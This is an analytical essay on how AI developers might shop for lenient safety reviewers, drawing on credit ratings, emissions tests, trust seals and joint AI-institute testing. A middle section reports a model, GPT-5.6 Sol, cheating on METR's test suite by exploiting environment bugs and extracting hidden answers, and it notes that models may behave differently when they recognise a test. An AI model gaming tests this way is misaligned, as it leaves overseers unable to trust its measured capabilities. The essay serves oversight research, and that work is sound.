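The agencies' worst failures before 2008 were in structured debt, not ordinary corporate bonds. A bank would pool many loans or bonds and sell claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The lowest tranches took the first losses, so the top ones could receive an AAA rating, the safest grade, even if many of the underlying loans were risky. One common form of this debt was the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. The bank chose which agencies to hire, and until later reforms it could pay a small fee to end the contract and keep an unwelcome rating private.

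*Rating Shopping or Catering* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) investigates whether banks picked the most favourable honest ratings or agencies softened their own. The initial sample was 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. Moody's and S&P both rated about 85% of this AAA debt. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, they agreed on 96% of the debt by value.

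Griffin and colleagues found that CDOs rated AAA by both agencies were more likely to have a formal event of default (a breach of terms set out in the prospectus) than those rated by only one. The odds for CDOs with one rating were about 0.28 times the odds for those with two, or 0.37 times after adjusting for how risky investors had thought the CDO was when they bought it. If the agencies had kept to their standards and the banks had only shopped for ratings, the CDOs with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because they would have met both agencies' standards.

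This test has a weakness, because only about a tenth of the CDOs had a rating from just one of the two agencies, and those may have been unusual in other ways. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), by contrast, found that in a smaller group of deals, tranches with one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect from shopping. But its data ended in January 2008, before many of the losses appeared, and it studied the assets inside CDOs, while Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves.

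Griffin and colleagues then obtained the detailed assumptions that both agencies had used for 716 CDOs. The agencies agreed on the ratings even though their estimates of the probability of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how strongly defaults would move together differed by 57%. Putting each agency's assumptions into the same model produced AAA tranches that differed in size by about 10%.

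Each agency had closed much of the gap by departing from its own model. S&P typically added 7% to its own result when Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's did, and Moody's added 3.5% when S&P's assumptions were more generous by 10%. Larger upward adjustments predicted worse downgrades later, although adjustments made for good reasons, such as information that the model left out, should have made the ratings more accurate. The agency that had originally been more worried about a CDO also tended to downgrade it more severely.

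This could happen without the agencies speaking to each other, because they published their methods and a bank could selectively tell one agency what the other was likely to say. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a team at Moody's, told the official US inquiry into the financial crisis that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

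An AI developer could do what the bank did, since it knows what each of its reviewers has found and can tell one that another is less concerned. That reviewer could then move towards its rival's view in many defensible ways, such as spending less time on elicitation or treating a borderline result as noise. Two reports that agree might therefore contain less information than they appear to, even if the reviewers began with quite different opinions.

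AI reviews differ from CDO ratings in important ways, though. AI reviewers usually have separate assignments and don't grade the same model on a common scale, so they have few directly comparable findings to adjust to match one another's. They also have nothing as valuable to sell as an AAA rating, which many investors needed in order to buy. The nearest equivalent is a finding that the model falls below a capability threshold. Outsiders could also reconstruct each rating agency's adjustments from the large numerical record of CDO ratings, but no similar record exists for AI reviews.

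### Emissions tests with the same pass mark

Credit rating agencies each use their own method, which could explain their leniency. If it does, giving every reviewer the same criteria would remove most of the problem. Vehicle emissions tests offer a way to check this, because the law sets the limits and every garage is supposed to apply them. The driver chooses and pays the garage, and wants the car to pass. Most of the harm from a false pass falls on other people, who breathe the exhaust.

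Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Cleaner cars in competitive areas could explain the higher pass rate, but not the greater loss of customers. The study compared garages and was not an experiment. Some drivers might also have left out of annoyance and not to find a more lenient tester, though the garage would still lose their business by being strict.

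Bennett and colleagues argue that this kind of misconduct is especially likely when firms cannot compete freely on price. A garage that cannot lower its price can still attract customers by making its test easier to pass. Something similar could happen in AI if reviewers all charged the same regulated fee, or charged nothing, as METR does. They would then have to attract developers in other ways, which could include useful ones, such as better expertise or security, but also less demanding reviews.

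The study is the best evidence here that common criteria do not stop reviewers from competing on leniency when the client chooses the reviewer and the reviewer carries out the test. AI reviewers would have more room for leniency than garages, because testing a frontier model involves much more judgement than measuring exhaust. Each client is also worth far more to an AI reviewer than to a garage with many customers, because losing one of six developers means losing a large part of its market.

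Other features of AI review should make it more honest. Journalists and rival researchers read METR's reports closely, while almost nobody reads a garage's test results. A driver who wants a false pass may find a garage that doesn't care about clean air, but people who join a small nonprofit to study dangerous AI probably care about getting the right answer. This second protection depends on who is in the field, and it would weaken if most of the growth came from firms for which AI review was simply another service.

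### When competition makes reviewers stricter

Competition usually improves a product because customers leave the worse seller. The economist Johannes Hörner (2002) applied this idea to reputation, and Becker and Milbourn acknowledge his argument, as do Bolton and colleagues. A rival can make the loss of reputation a credible threat, whereas people with only one reviewer may have to go on using it after a scandal. Suppose a monopoly agency's future business is worth 20, and it would keep half of that even if investors caught it lying. It risks losing only 10, so the chance of exposure must be at least 20% to keep it honest. If a rival is ready to take over all its work, the agency risks losing the full 20, and a 10% chance is enough.

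Some evidence suggests that competition can improve ratings. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2008) found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best. Becker and Milbourn, who summarise this result, say it depends on a particular model of what the ratings should have been. They also cite research finding that competition has good effects among equity analysts, who recommend shares. Investors who use the analysts' advice pay for it indirectly and soon learn whether short-term predictions were right. Even in corporate bonds, Covitz and Harrison (2003) found that the agencies' concern for their reputation outweighed their conflicts of interest between 1997 and 2002. Those years overlap with Becker and Milbourn's data, but Fitch was still gaining market share for much of that time.

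The effect of competition also seems to depend on who pays the competitor. Griffin and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Xia, which found that S&P's corporate ratings improved when it competed with Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. Unlike Fitch, whose entry gave issuers another firm to hire, Egan-Jones gave investors a second opinion that issuers could not buy. In the market for government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* also reports a weaker tendency to inflate ratings for market share. Because competition can raise quality, Becker and Milbourn's results do not establish a general rule about reviewers.

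For this to work in AI, the people who rely on a review have to value strictness enough to change the developer's choice. Suppose a pass from a strict reviewer is worth 10 to a developer, in extra sales or cheaper insurance, and a failure is worth nothing. The developer thinks it has a 70% chance of passing the strict review and a 95% chance of passing a lenient one. The strict review is then worth 7 on average, and the developer will choose it only if a lenient pass is worth less than about 7.4, a discount of at least 26%. A developer that knows its model would fail the strict review will choose the lenient one whatever the discount.

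Buyers can apply such a discount only if they can tell the reviewers apart before something goes wrong. The CDO investors treated a second rating as a sign of quality and accepted lower yields on AAA debt that both agencies had rated. Griffin and colleagues estimate that this added about $1.5 million to the price of a typical CDO, around three times the fee for a rating. But the debt with two ratings did worse than the debt with one. Investors' demand for credible reviews had given banks a reason to buy more reviews, without giving the agencies a reason to be stricter. In AI, Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditor had and which methods it used. Without that information, buyers may be reassured more by a well-known auditor than by a demanding test.

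Buyers must also care about the harm. The policy researcher Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, contrasts AI with buildings, whose buyers want strict fire codes because they don't want their own property to burn down. Some buyers of AI might prefer a developer whose reviewer asks for as little as possible, because they take this as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others, so this preference could be rational. Credit ratings had the same problem. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that ratings quality had "surprisingly few friends", because issuers wanted high ratings and investors did not want downgrades of bonds they already owned.

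Insurers have a stronger reason to prefer strict reviewers, since they pay when something goes wrong. They could charge a developer more if its reviewer had missed problems in the past. But they would need enough claims to learn which reviewers miss problems, and they would ignore harms that their policies excluded. Courts could also reward strictness by giving little weight to a lenient review when a developer claims to have been careful. But courts would do this only after the harm, so it would influence the choice of reviewer only if developers expected it years earlier.

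Governments may be the most promising audience for strict reviews right now. An official who can hold back a release, as American officials did with GPT-5.6, can also refuse a report from a lenient reviewer, and a developer who expects this has no reason to commission one. The British and American governments can also test some of the same models themselves, which gives their officials a way to distinguish strict reviewers from lenient ones that most buyers lack.

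## Which developers volunteer for review

When review is voluntary, a developer can avoid a strict reviewer by skipping review. Readers of a favourable report therefore need to know what kind of developer tends to ask for review, as well as how strict the reviewer was. The danger is adverse selection, in which bad parties come forward disproportionately because outsiders cannot tell them from good ones.

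### How a certificate can become a bad sign

A careful developer may decide that its reputation is already good enough and that a review would only take up staff time and risk leaks. A careless developer has more to gain from a certificate, if it expects to get one.

Suppose a voluntary scheme is open to 60 careful developers and 40 careless ones. If 30% of the careful and 80% of the careless apply, the reviewer gets 18 careful applicants and 32 careless ones. A lenient reviewer who passes 90% of the careful and 60% of the careless will issue about 35 certificates, 16 to careful developers and 19 to careless ones. About 46% of certificate holders are then careful, compared with 60% of all developers and 68% of those without a certificate, so a buyer would do better to pick a developer that doesn't have one.

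If the reviewer passes only 10% of careless applicants, the share of certificate holders who are careful rises to about 84%, even though the same developers apply. The certificate counts as evidence that a developer is careful only if the reviewer passes fewer than about 34% of careless applicants. A reviewer could therefore fail 60% of them and still issue a certificate that misleads buyers.

These application rates are invented, and the frontier industry has far fewer firms than this example. With six companies, one company's decision whether to apply could reverse the result.

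### Trust seals on websites

Something similar seems to have happened with the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. Sites paid an organisation such as TRUSTe for the right to show its logo. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the members of two such schemes with other sites, using automated tests of about half a million popular sites by the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and looked for spyware.

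Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Of 287 sites with the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a rival scheme, three (1%) were untrustworthy. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' assessments of themselves, whereas BBBOnLine required sites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Both schemes charged the sites they certified, TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnLine up to $7,000, so the source of their funding does not explain the difference.

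Sites with forms or downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, and they might also be more eager to get seals. Edelman therefore repeated the TRUSTe comparison using only these sites, and the seal was still a bad sign, though a weaker one. The good result for BBBOnLine is much less certain because it rests on three bad sites and is not statistically significant. For sites with forms or downloads, one of the paper's tables gives a negative estimate, which contradicts the text and may be a misprint. The study is therefore better evidence that a lax seal can be a bad sign than that a stricter one is a good sign.

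SiteAdvisor's tests also differed somewhat from what TRUSTe certified. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that customers took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true and Edelman's result could still hold, because a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. But Edelman knew only which sites held seals, not which had applied, so he could not tell how much of the result came from bad sites applying more often and how much from TRUSTe approving them.

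If users had understood this, they would have ignored the seal, and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some users were slow to learn and that TRUSTe's early members had given it a good reputation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. This comparison assumes that the sites' behaviour had not changed by the time of the tests. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 privacy certificates. It later closed the scheme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

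### When a strict reviewer is worth choosing

In theory, safer developers should also volunteer for review. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Buyers cannot see the scores, so they assume each developer has the average, 6. The developers with 8 and 10 therefore gain from a public review. Once they have been reviewed, buyers will expect the other three to average 4, so the developer with 6 gains from a review too. That lowers the expected average to 3, which gives the developer with 4 a reason to follow. Only the developer with 2 has no reason to volunteer, and buyers can infer its low score. This works only if reviews are cheap and accurate and buyers notice who has not had one.

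*The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion for a firm that knows how good its new product is. A firm with a good product wants a public test, and a firm with a bad one has to copy it, because refusing would reveal that its product is bad. Firms with bad products also copy the choice of test, so choosing a strict reviewer is not evidence of quality until the result is known. In the model, firms always choose either the toughest test available or the softest.

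A simplified example that leaves out what buyers learn for themselves shows why. Suppose a soft test passes every good product and 60% of bad ones, while a tough test passes 40% of good products and no bad ones. If buyers initially see a 20% chance that the product is good, a soft pass raises their estimate only to 29%. With the tough test, a good product has a 40% chance of convincing buyers completely and a 60% chance of leaving their estimate at 13%, for an average of 48%. But if buyers start at 80%, a soft pass raises their estimate to 87%, while the tough test leaves it at an average of 82% for a good product. A firm that buyers distrust should therefore risk the tough test, while a trusted firm should choose the soft one.

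*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) also finds that the owners of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes the basic model. In it, everyone knows part of a technology's value, but the rest is hidden even from its owner. The owner looks for the friendliest certifier whose approval will still persuade people to use the technology.

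For example, suppose the hidden part is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and +10, and people adopt the technology only if they expect its total value to be at least zero. If the known part is −2, the certifier can approve anything with a hidden part above −6, because the average hidden part of approved technologies is then +2, which offsets the known part. This gives the owner an 80% chance of approval. If the known part is −6, the certifier must reject anything with a hidden part below +2, and the owner's chance falls to 40%. Owners of weak technologies can also make concessions to users, such as free licences.

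Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 organisations that set technical standards. Friendlier organisations tended to demand fewer concessions and to work in more mature technical fields. Maturity is only a rough measure of how attractive a field's technologies are, so these results support the theory only modestly.

If AI works the same way, a well-regarded developer may be more likely than a distrusted one to choose a friendly reviewer. OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other reviewers fit this pattern because they followed the Hugging Face break-in, but a single case can have many explanations.

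### Moving down after a rejection

*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) contains the model that comes closest to predicting that strong developers choose strict reviewers. In the model, a strict certifier approves only high-quality products, a lower-tier certifier approves anything acceptable, and neither publishes its rejections. If sellers know their own chances of approval, the more confident ones try the strict certifier and the rest go straight to the lower tier.

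Sellers rejected by the strict certifier can then quietly apply to the lower-tier one, so its approval carries a stigma. Suppose half of all acceptable products are high quality and sellers don't know which theirs are. If everyone goes straight to the lower tier, a product approved there has a 50% chance of being high quality. That chance falls to 33% if half of the sellers try the strict certifier first, and to zero if they all do. The stigma gives the remaining sellers a reason to try the strict certifier too.

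Whether sellers try the strict certifier first depends on how much a delay would cost them and how likely a rejection is to leak. Suppose a product is worth 10 to its seller if buyers know it is of high quality, 4 if they know it isn't, and 7 if they think the chances are even. When everyone else uses the lower tier, going straight there is worth 7. If applying a second time delays the launch and reduces the product's value by a tenth, trying the strict certifier first is worth 8.15 on average when rejections stay secret, but only 6.8 when they are certain to leak. If the delay halved the product's value, going straight to the lower tier would be better even if rejections stayed secret.

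Both conditions seem to discourage AI developers from trying a strict reviewer. Developers often have only days before a launch, and people in a small field are likely to hear about a failed review. Farhi and colleagues find that forcing certifiers to disclose rejections never hurts sellers as a group, since it can stop them from all gambling on the strict test, which damages the lower tier. But disclosure may leave buyers less informed, because fewer products go through the strict test. Farhi and colleagues add that the case for disclosure would be stronger if buyers were naive.

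### Whether buyers notice the reviewer

In these models, buyers know how strict each reviewer is. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2008), in *Uncertain Certification Standards*, drop this assumption. When a product earns a label whose standard buyers don't know, they think somewhat better of the product and somewhat worse of the label. When a product has no label, buyers allow that the standard may be very high.

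In one example, quality and the standard are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If buyers know the standard, products that meet it are on average 0.5 better than those that don't. If buyers don't know it, they expect a difference of only 0.33, so a label is worth a third less to the firm that earns it. A firm with a poor reputation gains especially little, because buyers conclude that any label it can get must be easy to earn. Adding more labels makes the problem worse, since a firm might have earned only the easiest one.

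TRUSTe's success suggests that customers may respond to a seal without knowing how strict its standards are. Edelman points out that firms could measure a seal's effect on sales by showing it to only some visitors, and hundreds of firms kept renewing theirs. There is little comparable evidence on whether buyers of AI care who reviewed a model. To judge a review, a business customer would have to know that METR does very different work from a firm hired to check a single safeguard, and most probably don't.

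Adverse selection is most likely when careless developers expect to pass, buyers cannot judge the reviewer, and nobody notices which developers have not volunteered. Good developers are more likely to volunteer when careless ones would struggle to pass and staying out attracts attention. Absences are much easier to notice in frontier AI than they were on the web, where people could easily overlook one missing seal among half a million sites. Officials and journalists can list the leading AI developers from memory.

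### Which AI developers have come forward

Until recently, going without outside review could not count against an AI developer, because almost all developers did so. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*, a blog post from before 2025, found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. It found only one recent case of a developer giving an outside evaluator access before release. Google DeepMind had given the British government's institute access, but it was shallow. Harbaugh and colleagues show how such a situation can last. If buyers do not expect a label, a firm loses little by not having one, so good firms may not get one either.

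By 2026 some developers had begun to volunteer for review, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part in METR's study of misalignment risks. These companies also did relatively well in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had outside experts grade developers' safety practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta was fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

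The developers with better grades were the ones who came forward, which looks like the opposite of the TRUSTe result. But the comparison is partly circular, because outside testing raises a company's grade on the index. The Future of Life Institute put OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing", and credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. METR also may not have asked the three companies that failed. The grades cover safety as a whole, so they don't measure how many outside reviews each company had or how strict the reviewers were.

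Volunteering for a review is also less risky if a bad result has few consequences. According to Axios, the index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A developer that has not firmly promised to pause has less to fear from a strict reviewer, so its willingness to be reviewed is weaker evidence that it is confident in its model.

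Late reviews are harder to interpret than missing ones. Farhi and colleagues observe that when an academic paper comes out late, readers can't tell whether another journal rejected it, the editors were slow, or the author was slow. An outside report that appears weeks after a model's release is just as ambiguous. The developer may have given access too late, as with SecureBio's four days with Astra, or the reviewer may have needed more time. The developer may also have received a harsher review earlier, but to check this, outsiders would need to know when it first approached a reviewer and which one.

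### What mandatory review would change

If a law required every developer to have a review, developers could no longer choose whether to apply. The table compares voluntary and mandatory review for the same 60 careful and 40 careless developers.

| Scheme | Reviewer | Careful share of certificate holders | Careful share of developers without a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Lenient | 46% | 68% |
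| Voluntary | Strict | 84% | 54% |
| Mandatory | Lenient | 69% | 27% |
| Mandatory | Strict | 93% | 14% |

When review is mandatory, even a lenient reviewer's certificate is a good sign about the developer, because careful developers can no longer opt out. A missing certificate can then only mean that the developer failed. Harbaugh and colleagues also find that mandatory certification reduces the confusion that unknown standards cause. But in this example, a strict reviewer in a voluntary scheme still produces a better group of certificate holders than a lenient reviewer in a mandatory one.

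Making review mandatory does not determine which reviewer a developer picks. In Gill and Sgroi's model, a firm with a limited range of tests still picks either the softest or the toughest, so a firm that prefers the softest test will take the softest one the law allows. Developers can choose both whether to be reviewed and by whom under California's new framework for independent assessments, which is voluntary according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

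Suppose the law requires a review but lets each developer choose between the strict reviewer and the lenient one, and both issue the same certificate. The careless developers will all go to the lenient reviewer, where 24 of the 40 pass. Even if every careful developer chooses the strict one, where 54 of the 60 pass, only 69% of certificate holders are careful, the same share as if the strict reviewer did not exist. A buyer could then tell the careful certificate holders from the careless ones only by looking up the reviewer's name.

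## What a common test suite can and cannot fix

The reviewer's name would matter less if every reviewer ran the same tests. A common test suite is a single set of tasks and scoring rules that reviewers apply to every developer's models. The argument that it would end reviewer shopping goes like this:

1. A reviewer needs discretion to be lenient, because otherwise it must either report the result or lie.
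2. A common suite removes that discretion by fixing the tasks and how to score them.
3. Results become comparable, so outsiders can see when one reviewer's findings are unusually mild.
4. A lenient reviewer therefore has nothing to sell.

A reviewer usually needs discretion to be lenient. The rating agencies softened their CDO ratings through adjustments they could defend as expert judgement. A reviewer that invents a score risks being caught if somebody repeats the test. But the emissions garages seem to have competed on leniency even though the law fixed their pass mark, because they still carried out the tests themselves.

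### Choices that a fixed suite leaves open

An AI reviewer has more choices to make than a garage inspecting a car. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score favors the developer, so the lenient choice is the one that makes the model look less capable.

| Choice | Lenient option |
|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | Use basic prompts and a small computing budget |
| Model version | Test an earlier, weaker version than the one the developer will release |
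| Safeguards | Leave them on, so that refusals hide what the model can do |
| Number of attempts | Count only the first attempt at each task |
| Scoring | Treat doubtful successes as failures |
| Threshold for concern | Set it just above the score, or call the result inconclusive |

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its result. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each try has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. A reviewer could accurately report either figure. The ten-try figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying until something works, and the single-try figure is more relevant if one failure would expose the attacker.

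Even with a common test, developers can still choose among versions of a model, as on Chatbot Arena, where they could try many versions in private. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, whichever options the reviewer picks.

### One suite and three answers

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a model's result can depend on scoring. METR (2026) used its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, a collection of software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to estimate its "50% time horizon", the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%.

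METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and GPT-5.6 Sol did this often. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same basic software. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

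| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and the tasks were the same. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

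One reason to count cheating as failure is that a model that has found the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat, and skill at finding loopholes is itself a capability that should worry a safety reviewer, so there is also a case for counting cheating as success. Discarding the attempts avoids the decision, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

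A lenient reviewer would choose 11.3 hours and could truthfully say that this was the standard method. If a common suite fixed in advance how to score cheating, no reviewer could choose the scoring after seeing the results. The suite would also need rules on how hard to look for cheating, because any cheating the reviewer misses counts as success. In this case a careless reviewer would make the model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than a careful one would. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the suite would have to fix those as well.

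The suite also did not settle whether the model was too dangerous. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but a stricter reviewer with the same three numbers could have refused to give an opinion until it had a better test.

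### How much honest teams differ

Government AI institutes have tried to get matching results from the same tests. They have no client to please, so the differences between their results give a rough idea of how much leniency a commercial reviewer could pass off as ordinary variation.

In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9% on GSM8K in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. After sharing their code and records, the teams traced the differences to limits on the length of answers and to the software that picked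 out the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

On a reading test called SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately wrote their prompts differently. The British team gave basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions and got 82.7. If this had been a test for a dangerous capability with a threshold of 80, only the American team would have found that the model crossed it.

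The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) ran a second exercise in February 2025 on testing in different languages and on how AI graders compare with human ones. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which covered agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One part tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The network standardised almost everything, including 156 tasks for each language, the tools, the definitions of a pass and a fail, and the instructions for human graders. Singapore ran the main tests on a single platform.

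Grading still varied. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, when some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed them for partly complying, while some AI judges passed them because they had not finished. Human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing names. If a suite lets reviewers choose their own judge, they can therefore easily pick a lenient one.

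The cybersecurity part of the exercise gives more support to a common suite. British, European Union and Australian teams tested two openly available models on two sets of hacking challenges, starting from identical settings and then changing them one at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the success rate. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference, and raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened the results of only one model. If this is true more generally, a suite that specifies the tasks removes the choice that affects results most.

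That may be too optimistic, because the teams tried only two alternative prompts and two ways of removing tools. They also found that, on the easier benchmark, one model solved 57% of tasks in only some of its ten attempts, and the other model did so for 49%. A rule on how to count attempts would therefore affect the results for about half of those tasks.

Singapore and South Korea later tested what happens when teams share the tasks but build their own test environments. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12 office and customer service tasks involving sensitive data. The two teams used the same scoring criteria and AI judge, and ran each model ten times on each task.

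On the six tasks Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35.0% of Korea's. Almost all of this gap came from differences in correctness. The model handled the data safely in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's, so the two teams would have agreed about its safety. On Korea's six tasks, however, they disagreed about which model met the most criteria for correctness.

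Baek and colleagues did not isolate the causes, since they wanted to observe the same problem under different conditions. The differences between the two environments included how a simulated user talked to the agent, whether some tools were live or mock, and when a run had to stop. Singapore also left out 17 runs that had not finished within the limit. This raised one model's rate of fully correct runs on the Korean tasks to 74.5%, from the 68.3% it would have had if its unfinished runs were counted as failures.

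### Whether a lenient reviewer would stand out

With differences this large, a lenient reviewer is hard to spot. Suppose each reviewer's scores for the same model have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a lenient reviewer's scores are also 5 points too low on average. The gap between its score and an honest reviewer's would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so one comparison couldn't reliably distinguish leniency from chance. The two reviewers would have to test about eight of the same models before the average gap was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If a stricter protocol reduced the standard deviation of each reviewer's scores to 1 point, one comparison would usually be enough.

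A common test suite can reveal a lenient reviewer only if two reviewers test the same version of the same model, which is unlikely while developers give each reviewer a separate assignment. When only one reviewer has tested a model, outsiders can't tell whether a low score means that the reviewer was lenient or that the model was weak. Adopting a common suite does not by itself lead to a second test, though a regulator could order one.

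A common suite might even make catering easier, because AI reviewers could compare their scores and adjust them to match one another's, as Moody's and S&P did with their CDO ratings. If several reviewers all drifted towards the mildest score, none would stand out. Reviewers could avoid this by submitting their results before they see anyone else's.

### Why suites wear out

A suite also becomes less useful with age. Models may learn the answers during training, the tasks may turn out to be faulty, and the best models may reach the top of the scale. OpenAI encountered all three problems across two coding benchmarks.

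SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a public software project and asks it to fix the code. In 2024, OpenAI had experts check 1,699 of these problems, with three experts per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers widely adopted this smaller set as a measure of coding ability.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, such as a particular function name, while others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set. If they are impossible and the rest are sound, a perfect model that had never seen the answers would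 score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Some models had also seen the answers. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these had a hidden test that required a setting the instructions did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

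OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated process with a final human check had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers had found 249.

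The 30% of tasks found to be broken cannot all be impossible, since one model scored 80.3%. Some were too easy, because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who checked the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, which fits the best score fairly well. The writer reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

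A different problem with METR's suite is that it has too few hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours therefore depends mostly on extrapolating the curve beyond the tasks in the suite.

The effect of training on a suite's questions depends on what the suite tests. A model that has learned the answers to a dangerous capability test looks more dangerous than it is, which the developer won't want. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the same training makes the model look safer, so developers have a reason to do it. In both cases, reviewers who no longer trust the score have to rely on their own judgement again, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If nobody maintains a common suite, reviewers will therefore gradually regain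 the discretion that it removed.

### Who controls the suite

Developers who once shopped among reviewers could instead put pressure on whoever writes and maintains the common tests. If the official tests were lenient, they would affect every review in the industry rather than only one reviewer's clients, and developers would no longer need to shop around.

Developers already have some influence over the most widely used suites. OpenAI selected the problems for SWE-bench Verified, used the results to track its own models and decided when the benchmark was no longer good enough. Its reasons were sound, and it published the evidence against its own work. But if it had instead retired the benchmark because a competitor was winning, an outsider could not easily have known.

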